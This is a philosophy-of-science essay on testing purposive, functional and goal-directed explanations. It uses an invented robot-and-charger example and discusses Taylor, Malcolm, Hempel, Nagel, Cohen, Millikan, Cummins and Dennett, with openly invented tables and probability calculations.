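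The defender may reply that the robot remembers a charger at cell 9 and wrongly takes it to be still there. This is a reasonable hypothesis, and it can be tested. The tester lets the robot arrive at cell 9, find nothing, and start again from cell 5. A robot that seeks the charger should try the left-hand end within a number of runs that she and the defender agree on beforehand, whereas a robot that always goes right will keep arriving at the same empty cell.

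It helps to measure each assumption independently of the behaviour under test. Ayers (1984), in *Psychological Behaviorism, Explanation and Action*, gives the example of a psychologist who defines "hunger" by hours without food or by a change in blood sugar. For the robot, the equivalent is the charge in its battery. A charge of 4 per cent would count against the defender's claim that the robot was not trying to charge. A tester can check ability just as directly by taking something else that the robot approaches, putting it at cell 1, and seeing whether the robot can get there.

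The tester cannot check every possible excuse, because the list has no end. Malcolm (1968), in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, discussed a man whose hat has blown onto a roof. He wants it back and believes he has to climb a ladder to get it, but he stays on the ground. There may be no ladder, he may be afraid of heights, or he may suspect that someone will take the ladder away once he is up. He may also realize, just before climbing, that he will look ridiculous. Some of these "countervailing factors" are themselves desires and beliefs, and each could have its own exceptions. But the tester can decide before the run which excuses she will accept and how she would verify them. Any excuse she thinks of afterwards is a new hypothesis that needs a new run.

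Even then there may be no answer. Malcolm imagined a youth who says he wants to be a trapeze artist and believes that this takes daily exercise, but is too lazy to do it. The youth may have a real goal that laziness interferes with, or he may only be saying he has one. Malcolm thought that one might have to know him very well to tell which, and that in some cases no answer is definitely right.

### Whether a dependence law can always take over

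Even if the purposive law passes every test, the robot's circuits still determine each of its moves, just as an animal's nervous system determines its movements. An account of the circuits or the nerves will consist of dependence laws, with no reference to goals. One might conclude that the purposive law was only a stand-in for those laws.

Taylor thought that observation would have to decide between purposive and mechanistic explanation, and that the evidence available in 1964 was not sufficient. The physiologist Denis Noble attacked this position in 1967. In *Kathy Wilkes, Teleology, and the Explanation of Behaviour*, Noble (2022) recalls objecting that Taylor's defence seemed to need differences in behaviour with no corresponding difference in the nervous system, which he found hard to accept as a physiologist. Taylor replied that his defence did not need this. Every piece of behaviour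 (B1, B2, B3 and so on) could have its own neural event (E1, E2, E3 and so on), and the Bs may still form a pattern that explains them while the Es, taken as a series, are disordered. Noble answered that the validity of purposive explanation then becomes a conceptual issue, not an empirical one.

The objection succeeds against anyone who bases purposes on a gap in the physics, and Taylor was right to stop relying on one. His reply describes a real possibility, but whether something is "disordered" depends on the quantities used to describe it. Suppose an engineer records the state of the robot's circuits as a long code number for each of the 72 combinations of robot and charger positions on the bare row. The codes look like noise, although every move is towards the charger. Then she notices that one digit stands for the robot's cell and another for the charger's. Subtracting the first from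 the second gives her a one-line rule: go right if the result is positive and left if it is negative. The codes had looked disordered only because she had not thought of describing them by that difference.

So Noble's rejoinder is partly right. Whether the neural events have a pattern depends on which concepts are allowed to count, and no experiment settles that. But experiments can test whether a *particular* dependence law covers the same cases as the purposive law. The engineer's one-line rule fails when the door at cell 7 is shut, because the rule implies a move to the right and the goal requires one to the left. Experiments cannot establish that no dependence law would do as well as the purposive one, since after each failure somebody can propose another.

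Another critic, D. H. Mellor, charged Taylor with two fallacies in a 1968 note in the journal *Mind*. *Mellor's Mistakes about Taylor's The Explanation of Behaviour* (Holborow, 1970) defended Taylor in the same journal.

Bennett's rule, which keeps a purposive law as long as no single mechanical law covers the same cases, helps settle the conceptual part. In 1983 he allowed that two or three mechanical laws might also be enough to displace a purposive law. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations* (1991) he applied the rule to the thermostat. A single physical account covers the same cases as the account in terms of goals, and he concluded that the goal account is false as well as superfluous.

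That conclusion is too strong unless we already accept his condition as part of what "genuine" purpose means. When it is between 0 and 20 degrees outside, the heater adds whatever heat keeps the room at 20, and this remains true after someone has explained the thermostat. If two laws cover exactly the same cases, we may not need both, but neither makes the other false.

The rule also needs a limit on what counts as a single law, because anyone can join 72 separate moves into one long sentence. Bennett's leopard example supplies a limit, since the rival mechanical law there defined the smell by its chemistry and the movement by the muscles used. Much of behaviourist psychology would not meet that standard. As Ayers points out, the "response" in a Skinner box, the cage in which a rat earns food by pressing a bar, is a bar press and not a particular movement. A law about bar presses groups the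 rat's movements by what they bring about. That makes the law partly purposive already, so its success is poor evidence that psychology can do without purposive laws.

Noble has since come to side with Taylor. He now argues that molecules in a living cell move at random and that the larger system creates order by constraining them. For instance, the cell's proteins correct copying errors in DNA, reducing the error rate from about 1 in 10⁴ to about 1 in 10¹⁰. He concludes that higher-level explanations are indispensable. That may be true, but it doesn't follow that they are purposive. Noble's first example of large-scale order arising from random molecular motion is the pressure of a gas, and a gas has no goal.

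### Wants and movements

Malcolm denied that physiology could provide laws more basic than purposive ones, because he thought that purposive principles were not laws of nature. The principle behind the story of the hat is that people who have a goal, and believe that some behaviour is required for it, will behave that way if there are no countervailing factors. If the man had a ladder, no fear and no other reason to stay down, and still did not climb, then he did not want his hat back. The principle is therefore true because of what "want" means, and experience can neither confirm nor refute it. With a law that links a certain brain state to a raised right hand, however, it is still an open question whether the hand will go up, no matter how many interfering factors, such as a broken or tied arm, have been excluded.

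Malcolm seems to be right about the principle, but this does not affect the test. His principle includes "has the goal G" in its if-clause. Taylor's and Bennett's laws, applied to a particular system, do not, and the system may fail to obey them. A measurement can refute the statement that this table is a metre long, even though none could refute the statement that a metre is 100 centimetres. In the same way, a robot that fails the test gives us reason to deny that its goal is the charger, but does not refute Malcolm's principle.

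Malcolm's claim about which laws are more basic fails for a similar reason. He explained "more basic" with two imagined laws about hunger. Going without food for a certain time makes an animal hungry, but only if it produces a chemical condition in the tissues, and that condition makes the animal hungry whether or not it has fasted. The law about the tissues is therefore more basic. Malcolm argued that no law could be more basic than a purposive principle in this way, because the principle states a connection of meaning, which cannot fail to hold. But whether a particular rat does whatever gets it food depends on its brain, not on meaning, and a brain injury could stop it from doing so.

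Some philosophers also concluded from the connection of meaning that wanting cannot cause doing, because the two are logically linked. *Functional Explanations* (2014) gives the standard reply that logical relations hold between descriptions, while causal relations hold between the things described. For example, a burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, but this logical link does not stop the sun from being its cause. The reply answers the argument about causes but leaves open whether reasons and physiology provide two separate kinds of explanation, because explanations, unlike causal relations, depend on how things are described.

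The argument that gave Malcolm's paper its title is more ambitious. Suppose that physiologists have a complete theory that gives sufficient causes for every bodily movement without mentioning wants or intentions. The theory fully accounts for the man's movements on the ladder, so he would have moved that way even if he had not wanted his hat, and the want was not a cause. If such a theory were true, no purposive explanation of anyone's movements would be true. Malcolm also argued that nobody could consistently assert the theory, since asserting something is an intentional act.

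Alvin Goldman replied in *The compatibility of mechanism and purpose* (1969). He granted that a want can cause an act only if it was necessary for the act, leaving aside cases with more than one sufficient cause. But he denied that a sufficient cause in the brain makes the want unnecessary.

Goldman is right, and his point removes the main support for the incompatibility. If a brain state is sufficient for the man's climb, it does not follow that he would have climbed without wanting his hat, because without that want he might not have been in that brain state. Malcolm's conclusion requires the brain state to stay the same when the want is absent, and we have no reason to expect this just because the theory never mentions wants. Similarly, a diagram of the robot's circuits need not mention chargers, but if the robot had not been a charger-seeker, its circuits and its moves would have been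 different.

Malcolm had considered similar replies. He objected to identifying the want with the brain state, saying that it makes no sense to look for the location of an intention in someone's head. But Goldman's point does not require the two to be identical, only that in this case neither would have been present without the other. Malcolm also argued that if only a law of nature connected the want and the brain state, everybody could conceivably intend one thing and always do the opposite, which he thought absurd. His own principle rules this out, because a state that regularly led people to stay on the ground when nothing prevented them from climbing would not count as an intention to climb.

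In a postscript, Malcolm admitted that he was not entirely convinced by his position and had not really proved that the two kinds of explanation exclude each other. Jaegwon Kim later returned to the question in *Mechanism, purpose, and explanatory exclusion*. Ayers argued instead that the two explanations are compatible because they answer different questions. The philosopher Kathy Wilkes, whom Noble quotes, likewise found it increasingly difficult to think of real cases in which they compete to explain exactly the same thing.

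The test of a purposive law depends little on this dispute, as one of Malcolm's own cases shows. A boy drops a ball and runs after it. A technician predicts every movement of the boy's legs from the changing states of the boy's nervous system, without looking at where the ball is. Malcolm thought that enough demonstrations of this kind would make us stop explaining what people do by what they want. But we can still test the purposive law by kicking the ball in another direction. If the boy turns and follows it, the states the technician is reading must have changed when the ball changed direction, and both the purposive law and the technician's theory have passed the test. If he runs to the same spot wherever the ball goes, he is not running after the ball, and we could have found that out without the technician.

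## Testing a functional law

A researcher can test a purposive law by changing the situation and watching what the system does. A functional law is harder to test because it explains why a part or habit is there, and watching it at work does not show how it arose.

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, imagined a ruined ancient building where a large piece of stone had fallen onto a mosaic of the zodiac and stuck there. Local people have told the time by its shadow for centuries, and Cummins allowed that such long use can give a thing a function. A visitor who takes the stone for a sundial would be right about how people use it, but wrong to say that it is there because its shadow shows the time, since nobody put it there.

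The tester therefore has to decide which of these claims she is testing before she chooses whether to measure the shadow or investigate the building's collapse.

### The heartbeat and the need it meets

Carl Hempel examined functional explanation in *The Logic of Functional Analysis* (1959). According to McLaughlin's *Basic Positions in Philosophy of Science* (2009), Hempel and Ernest Nagel both started from a technique that physiologists and anthropologists already used, studying a part by asking how it helps to keep the whole system going.

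Hempel's example was the statement that the heartbeat in vertebrates has the function of circulating the blood. This can't just mean that the heartbeat has the effect of circulating the blood, because it also has the effect of making heart sounds, and that is not its function. Hempel's suggestion was that circulation, unlike the sounds, meets a need. It brings food to the tissues and removes their waste, and the animal cannot work properly without this. He then asked whether meeting the need explains why the heartbeat is present. As an argument, the explanation would go like this:

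1. The animal is working properly in its present conditions.
2. In these conditions it works properly only if its tissues receive food and lose waste.
3. If its heart is beating, its tissues receive food and lose waste.
4. Therefore, its heart is beating.

Lines 1 and 2 imply that the tissues receive food and lose waste. Line 3 implies that they would do so if the heart were beating. But it does not follow that the heart is beating. The argument commits the fallacy of *affirming the consequent*, which is to infer "P" from "if P then Q" and "Q". If someone has hosed down the street, it is wet, but it may also be wet from rain.

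An artificial pump can keep the blood moving while the heart is stopped, so it is a *functional equivalent* of the heart, meaning a different item that would have the same useful effect in the same system. Salmon gives the example of the jackrabbit, which lives in hot places and loses heat through its large ears. Humans cool themselves by sweating and dogs by panting, so if we know only that an animal lives in the heat and has to cool itself, we can't deduce that it has large ears, or even that it probably does.

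Changing line 3 to "its tissues receive food and lose waste *only* if its heart is beating" makes the argument valid, but the new line is false because the pump can also circulate the blood. Weakening the conclusion to "something is circulating the blood" also makes the argument valid, but it then doesn't explain why that something is a heart.

Hempel concluded that functional analysis can suggest what to look for but does not explain why an item is present. Salmon instead thought that, since scientists use functional explanations legitimately, an explanation need not be an argument of the kind Hempel required. Even if Salmon is right, evidence that an item meets a need is not enough to show that the item is there *because* it meets the need.

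### Nagel's reply

Nagel accepted the "only if" version and tried to make it true by describing the system more narrowly. He took "the function of chlorophyll in plants is to enable them to photosynthesize" to mean that those plants need chlorophyll to photosynthesize. Some other substance might do the job in principle, but as far as anyone knew, no green plant used one. Similarly, a defender of Nagel can say that humans have evolved no way of moving their blood other than the heart, and can exclude patients on heart-lung machines.

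On this reading, a functional claim is easy to refute. A single green plant that photosynthesizes without chlorophyll would be enough. But it also counts some true claims as false. Cummins pointed out that his left kidney has the function of removing waste from his blood, although he could do without it as long as his right kidney worked. If one replies that only the pair has the function, then had anatomists at first discovered only the left kidney, whatever they said about its function would have been false. According to Salmon, Nagel himself doubted by 1961 that his reply would work in the social sciences.

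Cummins's deeper objection was that deducing that something is present does not explain why it is present. One can deduce a building's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow does not explain the height. Similarly, a botanist who observes photosynthesis can infer that the plant contains chlorophyll, because chlorophyll is part of the best explanation of photosynthesis, but the photosynthesis does not explain why the chlorophyll is there.

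### Specifying "proper working"

Cummins notes that Hempel did not define "proper working order", but Hempel insisted that anyone who uses such a phrase in a particular case give criteria for it. Otherwise no evidence could count against the explanation.

Salmon describes a rain dance of the kind anthropologists have studied. Its purpose is to bring rain, which it may never do, but it may also hold the community together in hard times. Suppose an anthropologist explains the dance by this second effect, and the village then stops dancing. If the village stays together, she can say that another custom has taken over. If it breaks up, she can say that its need went unmet. If half the people leave, she can say that a smaller village now counts as working properly.

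To make her claim testable, she has to say in advance what counts as staying together, for example that no more than one household in twenty leaves in a year (an invented figure). She also has to list the customs she would accept as substitutes for the dance. If the village then gives up the dance, adopts none of the substitutes and still stays together, the dance was not meeting a need.

The anthropologist's explanation also assumes that the village regulates itself, meaning that it will keep or replace whatever holds it together. No village can do this under all conditions, so Hempel required the hypothesis to include the range of conditions under which it can. A tester likewise has to specify a range of disturbances for any goal-directed system. If the anthropologist says that the village will replace a lost custom within two years during any drought shorter than three years, one such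 drought could show that she is wrong.

Cummins gave counterexamples in both directions to defining an organism's proper working as being alive and healthy. In some species of fish, the sex organs perform their function and the fish dies as a result. Adrenaline speeds up the metabolism and so helps overweight people lose harmful fat, but helping them lose fat is not its function. Artefacts are a further difficulty. *What Functions Explain* (2000) points out that Hempel's analysis does not apply to most of them, presumably because something like a doorstop does not belong to a system that has needs.

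### Laws without a known mechanism

The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that there could be good evidence for a functional law even if nobody knew how it worked. He was defending Marx's theory of history, which explains a society's economic structure by the fact that it helps the society's productive powers develop. In *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), he argued that such explanations rest on a *consequence law*, a law of the form "if A would bring about B, then A occurs". Charles Taylor's purposive law has a similar form, but a consequence law does not require anyone to pursue B. It also does not require a later event to cause an earlier one, because the fact that A *would* bring about B already holds before A occurs.

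To confirm a consequence law, we look for cases where A would bring about B and A occurs, and contrasting cases where A would not bring about B and A does not occur. Cohen held that enough of these cases can justify the law before anybody has found the mechanism. Williams (2004), in *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9*, quotes Cohen's example of a giraffe species that developed a long neck because it was useful for feeding. This explains why the species has the neck but not *how* the usefulness led to it. Cohen thought naturalists before Darwin could reasonably believe that animals have many of their features because those features are useful, even without knowing about natural selection.

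The example supports Cohen, but perhaps less than he thought. Many of those naturalists did have a mechanism in mind, a creator who designed animals to suit their surroundings. They had the wrong mechanism, but they were right that usefulness mattered. They had also seen useful features in a huge variety of species in very different conditions, so it was hard to think of anything else that could have produced the whole pattern. Social scientists rarely have that much evidence.

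The social theorist Jon Elster objected that a hidden third factor might produce the same correlation by causing both A and the situation in which A would bring about B, with neither causing the other. In *Marxism, Functionalism, and Game Theory* (1982), he distinguished the claim that institutions often have benefits that nobody intended or noticed from the stronger claim that these benefits explain the institutions. To support the stronger claim, one has to show how the benefits keep the institution going. Natural selection provides such a mechanism in biology, and Elster accepted that competition between firms can provide one in a market. He thought that most functional explanations in social science lacked a similar mechanism.

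### Forty industries

In one of Cohen's examples, the law is that if growth would cut a firm's costs, the firm grows. The numbers below are invented.

An economist studies 40 industries. For each one, she has to know whether growth *would* cut costs, even if no firm in it grew. She cannot infer this from whether firms grew, so she asks engineers to work out what it would cost to produce the same goods in larger factories. She then records whether the firms grew over the next ten years.

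| Would growth cut costs? | Industries | Industries where firms grew | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| No | 20 | 7 | 35% |

The result supports the law as a tendency, though not strongly. If the 20 industries with growing firms had been spread over the two groups at random, a gap at least this large in the law's favour would have occurred about one time in 18. The law does not hold without exception, because in seven industries growth would have cut costs but firms did not grow. Firms in some of those industries may have found a functional equivalent, such as sharing a factory, and the economist can check whether they did.

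The seven industries in the second row that grew without any prospect of savings do not contradict the law, since it implies nothing about them. But if there had been 13 of them, firms would have grown equally often with and without the prospect of savings, and the economist would have had no reason to think that savings explained growth.

She would also have learned much less if she had looked only at firms that grew and found that their costs fell. That would show an effect of growth, but not why the firms grew. A student in the seminar to which Williams contributed made this mistake with a study that found that children who ate breakfast did better at school. Social class turned out to explain the result. The teacher replied that even a correct finding of this kind would not be a functional explanation, which would require doing well at school to lead children to eat breakfast.

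Now suppose that loans were cheap in half of the 40 industries. Cheap loans could make growth cut costs, because larger firms could borrow to buy big, efficient machines. They could also lead firms to grow even when growth saved nothing, because owners could borrow to buy up their rivals. The economist therefore divides the industries again.

| Loans | Would growth cut costs? | Industries | Industries where firms grew | Share |
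|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Yes | 15 | 12 | 80% |
| Cheap | No | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Expensive | Yes | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Expensive | No | 15 | 3 | 20% |

The correlation has disappeared. Where loans were cheap, firms grew in 80% of industries whether or not growth would cut costs, and where loans were expensive, they grew in 20%. The first table showed a gap only because 15 of the 20 industries with possible savings had cheap loans, compared with 5 of the other 20. (Two of the groups are very small, so the economist cannot exclude a modest effect of savings.)

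However, a third factor that removes a correlation does not always refute the law. Suppose the numbers were the same, but the first column recorded whether managers planned to expand. If managers make such plans because they expect savings, the prospect of savings leads to growth through the plans, and the functional explanation is true. Yet once we know which firms had plans, also knowing the savings may not help us predict which firms grew. So the table alone cannot show whether the third factor refutes the law or explains how it works.

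The order of events helps distinguish the two. Cheap loans would have to come before the possibility of savings to cause it, while the plans would come afterwards. A better test is to change the consequences and keep everything else the same. For example, if a new machine makes large factories cheaper to run in some industries while loans cost the same as before, researchers can check whether firms in those industries start to grow.

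Elster is right, then, that the first table does not establish the functional explanation. But the economist can run the new-machine test without knowing how firms respond to possible savings, so Cohen is right that one can gather evidence for the explanation without knowing the mechanism. *Functional Explanation in Economics* similarly holds that identifying a function can be an important part of an explanation without being a complete one.

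The economist can test more with a proposed mechanism. If competition is responsible, small firms should fail more often than large ones, but only where size cuts costs. This pattern could appear even if the owners of the large firms had expanded out of vanity. If planning is responsible, the firms' records should contain estimates of the savings. Elster would call the planning explanation intentional, because it relies on the effects people expected rather than the effects growth actually had.

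According to the same seminar notes, the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe suggested another sign that unrecognised effects are responsible for a practice: people give erratic and unconvincing reasons for it and carry on even when those reasons don't apply. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because people also carry on with useless habits.

### A history of selection

Under Larry Wright's formula, a thing is there because it performs its function, so functions depend on actual causes. Salmon considered this kind of causal account the real breakthrough on functional explanation. But Cummins thought that Wright's "because" needed explaining as much as "function" did, and that the formula therefore gave no insight into how anyone confirms a functional theory.

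The formula also applies to things that have no function. In an example from the philosopher Christopher Boorse, a scientist notices a leak in a hose, but the escaping gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The leak is still there because the gas knocked him out, and the gas knocked him out because the leak was there. But knocking out scientists is not the leak's function.

Ruth Millikan avoided this problem in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) by requiring a history of copying. Roughly, she said that an item has the *proper function* of doing F if it is descended by copying from earlier items and exists partly because they did F. The leak has no proper function because it is not a copy of earlier leaks. A heart has the proper function of pumping blood because it is copied, through genes, from earlier hearts that pumped blood and so helped their owners have offspring.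 Most sperm never fertilise an egg, but fertilising eggs is still their proper function, because sperm exist today thanks to the few ancestors that succeeded. A heart that came together by accident a minute ago would have no proper function, however well it pumped.

Confirming a claim of this kind requires evidence about the past. Many protozoans, which are single-celled organisms, have a contractile vacuole, a small sac that collects water and expels it. In fresh water, this keeps them from bursting. Suppose an ancestral population had 500 organisms with a vacuole and 500 without, and that 400 of the first group and 100 of the second survived to reproduce. The share with a vacuole would rise from 50% in the original population to 80% among the survivors. If the vacuoles were inherited and made this difference by removing water, removing water is their proper function.

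Nobody has counts like these for the distant past, so biologists have to use indirect evidence. They can compare related species to work out whether the vacuole first spread in fresh water. They can also measure how much the vacuole helps survival today, but this is evidence about the past only if conditions were similar then. The claim would be false if the vacuole had spread by chance, or if its genes had spread only because they lay close to other, useful genes on the same chromosome. The second possibility is another case of Elster's hidden third factor.

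Cummins denied that natural selection explains why organisms have the parts they have. He pointed out that marine protozoans have no excess water to get rid of, yet they have contractile vacuoles, as freshwater protozoans do. He thought the explanation was almost certainly the same for both groups. Whether an organism has a vacuole depends on the genetic plan it inherits. Mutations change such plans regardless of what would be useful, and selection only removes the bad ones. Selection therefore explains why such organisms still exist, but not why they have vacuoles.

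This seems right about any single organism in the invented population, which has a vacuole because its parent had one. But a functional law is about a kind of organism, and selection explains why 80% of the survivors have a vacuole rather than 50%. The philosopher Karen Neander added that selection affects which plans arise. A complex organ may need many mutations. When selection spreads the early ones through a population, the next one is much more likely to occur in an organism that already has them. Cummins was therefore wrong to say that an organism's success has no effect at all on the plans.

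The marine vacuoles are not a serious problem for Millikan either. If marine species inherited them from freshwater ancestors, their past usefulness can explain why they exist even though they no longer remove excess water. Anyone who thinks the vacuoles have since lost their function can require the selection to be recent.

### What a part contributes

Cummins thought that scientists use functional analysis mainly to explain what a system can do. They break a complicated capacity down into simpler ones and show how these combine to produce it. An assembly line, for example, can make a car because each worker or machine can do one task and the tasks happen in the right order. A worker can do many other things, but his function is the task that helps explain how the line makes the car.

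He therefore defined functions relative to an analysis. A part of a system has the function of doing F, relative to an analysis of how the system can do G, if the part can do F and the analysis correctly explains G partly by the part's ability to do F. The part's history is irrelevant to whether it has a function in this sense.

An engineer can test such a claim by first checking that a machine on the line can do its task. She can then remove it and see whether production fails where the analysis implies it should. Next, she can install a functional equivalent, which is a different machine that does the same task. If production restarts, that is further evidence for the analysis, though it would count against a claim that the original machine was necessary. The analysis is wrong if the machine cannot do the task, or if the line was already making cars in some other way.

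The main worry about Cummins's account is that it counts too many things as functions. He discussed an analysis of the noise made by the circulatory system, in which the beating heart accounts for the throbbing. Everything in this analysis may be true, which seems to make audible throbbing a function of the heart. Cummins answered that an analysis is more worthwhile the simpler the parts' capacities are than the system's, the more the two differ in kind, and the more complex the parts' organisation is. The analysis of the noise scores poorly on all three criteria, so there is little point in talking about functions there. He admitted that this is a matter of degree. An experiment can show whether the heart causes the throbbing, but not whether the analysis is interesting enough for the throbbing to count as a function.

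Cummins's account also has trouble with malfunction. A heart too damaged to pump cannot do what his analysis requires, so on his account it lacks the function of pumping. On Millikan's account it still has that function but fails to perform it. However, Cummins can say that a pigeon's wings have the function of enabling it to fly even if flying no longer helps pigeons survive, because flight is still a complicated capacity that needs explaining.

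The same finding can therefore refute a functional claim on one account and be irrelevant to it on another. Suppose the claim is that the function of a freshwater protozoan's vacuole is to remove excess water. For Cohen, the corresponding law is that protozoans have a vacuole if it would remove excess water. The findings in the table are imaginary.

| Finding | Nagel | Cohen | Millikan | Cummins |
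|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some healthy members of the species have no vacuole and get rid of water in another way | Refutes it | Weak evidence against it | Irrelevant | Irrelevant to members with a vacuole |
| Vacuoles are equally common in species that have no excess water | Irrelevant | Evidence against it | Depends on their ancestry | Irrelevant |
| The vacuole spread only because its genes lay close to useful ones | Irrelevant | Evidence against it | Refutes it | Irrelevant |
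| One organism's vacuole is damaged and cannot expel water | Irrelevant to the species | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Refutes it for that organism |

A physiologist would probably begin by blocking the vacuole to see whether the organism swells and bursts. If it does, that is good evidence for the claim as Nagel or Cummins understood it. The result supports Millikan's version only if we also have reason to think that the vacuole kept the organism's ancestors from bursting, and that this is why they passed it on.

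## Which evidence bears on which explanation

As with the vacuole, evidence about the robot and its charger has to match the claim being made. The claim may be that the robot's habit of going right has a function, that the robot obeys a purposive law, or that it is a goal-directed system. An experiment that tests one of these claims may have no bearing on the other two.

| | Functional law | Purposive law | Goal-directed system |
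|---|---|---|---|
| The statement | Robots trained like this one go right because going right got them charged | The robot does whatever is required, in its situation, to reach the charger | The robot reaches the charger across a range of disturbances by compensating for them |
| What the tester observes | Whether the habit forms when going right brings a charge, and whether it forms when it does not | Which move the robot makes in each arrangement | Whether the robot arrives after each disturbance, with the compensating part switched on and off |
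| Over what time | The training period | One move at a time, in new arrangements | From the disturbance to the deadline |
| What she has to assume | No third factor produced both the charging and the habit | The robot is trying to charge, has the information, can make the move and has no stronger goal | The goal state, the deadline and the list of disturbances are the right ones to test |
| What would count against it | The habit forms just as often without the charge | The robot keeps making other moves although the assumptions hold | The robot fails inside the stated range, or does just as well with the part switched off |
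| How easily a defender can rescue it | With some difficulty, by finding a fault in the training record | Easily, by changing what the robot supposedly believes or wants | Easily, by shrinking the range, though each cut makes the statement less informative |

The last two columns are easy to confuse because both mention reaching the charger. Suppose a robot always sweeps the row, first to the right-hand end and then back to the left. If the charger is at cell 1, the robot arrives after 12 moves. With a deadline of 20 moves, it appears to be a system that reaches the charger wherever it is. With a deadline of 4 moves, the robot would have to turn left at once to reach cell 1, so it breaks the purposive law. The tests below use the shorter deadline.

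### Moving the charger and the lamp

The tester starts every run at cell 5 and records only the first move. In one arrangement she moves the charger to cell 1 and leaves the lamp at cell 9, and in the other she swaps them. She can also put a screen in front of the charger, so that the robot sees the lamp but not the charger. A robot that seeks the charger then has to rely on what it learned in training, where the charger was always under the lamp.

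| Arrangement | Always goes right | Goes towards the lamp | Purposive law, charger in view | Purposive law, charger hidden and supposedly under the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charger at 1, lamp at 9 | right | right | left | right |
| Charger at 9, lamp at 1 | right | left | right | left |

Real robots sometimes fail to make the move that the true law implies. Suppose that, whichever law is true, the robot makes the implied move in 90% of runs and the opposite move in 10% (an invented rate). The tester sets up the first arrangement with the charger in view, and the robot goes right. That move has a probability of 0.9 under "always goes right" and 0.1 under the purposive law, so it favours "always goes right" by 9 to 1. Three independent moves to the right have probabilities of 0.9³ = 0.729 and 0.1³ = 0.001 respectively, a ratio of 729 to 1.

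These ratios measure the strength of the evidence; how probable each law is after the test also depends on how probable it was before. If the tester first thought the purposive law twenty times as probable as "always goes right", one move to the right would leave the purposive law ahead by 20 to 9. Three moves to the right would put "always goes right" ahead by 729 to 20, or about 36 to 1.

The ratios also depend on whether slips are independent and how often they occur. If a jammed wheel caused one wrong move, it probably caused the next two as well, so three runs with the same jammed wheel provide no more evidence than one. The tester should also fix the slip rate beforehand, because otherwise someone could protect an explanation from contrary evidence by raising the rate afterwards. At a rate of 30%, the three moves favour "always goes right" by only about 13 to 1, and at 50% they favour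 neither explanation.

Hempel pointed out that a finding is relevant or irrelevant only with respect to a given hypothesis. For example, the three moves to the right count heavily against the purposive law but do not help decide between "always goes right" and "goes towards the lamp", since each move had a probability of 0.9 under both. To decide between those two, the tester needs the second arrangement. If the robot goes right in the first arrangement and left in the second, this pair of moves had a probability of 0.81 under the lamp law, 0.09 under "always goes right" and 0.01 under the purposive law. If it goes left both times, the result had a probability of no more than 0.09 under any of the three laws, and she should probably look for a fourth.

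### A false belief as an excuse

The calculation assumed that the robot knew where the charger was. If the screen was up, or if nobody had checked whether the robot's sensor reaches cell 1, a defender of the purposive law can say that the robot falsely believed the charger was under the lamp. Given that belief, the purposive law also implies a move to the right, and the ratio of 729 to 1 falls to 1 to 1.

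Repeating the test barely helps. Suppose the tester thinks the robot is as likely to have the false belief as not. The purposive law then gives a single move to the right a probability of 0.5 (half of 0.9 plus half of 0.1), so the move favors "always goes right" by 1.8 to 1. Three moves to the right favor it by almost exactly 2 to 1, and further moves to the right cannot raise the ratio above 2 to 1, because a charger-seeking robot with the false belief goes right as reliably as one that always goes right.

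The excuse is reasonable, at least at first. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, proposed that we should normally credit a system with true beliefs about whatever matters to it that it has had the chance to learn. On his view, we may add a false belief only if we can explain how it grew out of true ones. We can do that here, because the lamp had always hung over the charger before.

To test the defender's appeal to a false belief, the tester removes the screen and changes nothing else. If the robot now goes left, and goes right again once the screen is back, the defender was correct. Each such pair of moves had a probability of 0.81 under the purposive law with the false belief, and 0.09 under each of the two dependence laws.

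If the robot still goes right with the charger in plain view, the defender has to say that it sees the charger at cell 1 but believes it is at cell 9. Dennett observed that we hardly ever accept such ignorance in people. If someone was present, sighted and awake while another person loaded a gun, she will not convince us that she didn't know it was loaded. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) considers what happens if someone keeps defending such a claim. They could say that she took the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil, but then they would need another story to explain that fantasy. They can always add another story, but each one makes the original claim less believable.

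The robot may instead be unable to recognise a charger by sight. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggested a way to address this kind of doubt. In his example, an animal snaps up flies and sometimes bits of bark that the wind blows past. It may want flies and mistake the bark for a fly, or it may just want anything small and dark, in which case it has made no mistake. Dennett thought that only the animal's evolutionary history could justify saying it had made a mistake. Bennett replied that an observer can look at the animal's other behaviour. If it catches flies in several other ways and passes up every other chance to eat bark, that is evidence that it wants flies and was wrong about the bark.

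The tester can do the same with chargers and lamps in another room. If the robot docks at chargers that have no lamp and ignores lamps that plainly have no charger, it can recognise a charger, and its trips to the lamp on the row with the screen up were probably mistakes. If it also stops under lamps that plainly have no charger, there is no reason to call those trips mistakes.

The meaning of "want" always leaves an escape of this kind open, as in Malcolm's story of the hat. Sayre-McCord (1989), in *Functional Explanations and Reasons as Causes*, adds that when a person fails to act and has no excuse, we may have been wrong about either her want or her belief. The tester therefore has to settle one of the two separately. This is often easy for animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses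 about what an animal wants, so an observer can work out its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are in doubt. On the row, the screen gives the tester some control over the robot's beliefs, so it is more useful than another hundred runs.

### Why the functional explanation survives

None of these results counts against the functional explanation, which does not specify exactly what the habit is. Every habit in the tables above would have taken the robot to the charger in training, so the reward could have strengthened any of them.

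The robot can head for lamps even though the function of this habit is charging, since only charging earned the reward. Anyone who inferred the function from the tests alone would get it wrong.

Testing the functional explanation requires examining the training or repeating it. Suppose an engineer trains forty fresh copies of the robot, twenty with the usual reward and twenty with none (the numbers are invented). If 19 of the first twenty end up going right and only 10 of the others do, the reward made the difference. If 19 in each group go right, the reward did not make the difference, and the cause is perhaps something else, such as a sloping floor. She can then train a third group with the lamp switched off to find out whether the lamplight mattered. Biologists who study the distant past of a species can't rerun its history in this way.

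When people accept functional explanations in everyday life, they seem to treat this history as part of the claim. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld describe an experiment in which Lombrozo and Carey gave adults short stories, each with a why-question and a possible answer. Participants accepted an answer that cited a function only if they also agreed that the thing would probably not have had the property if the property had not had that effect.

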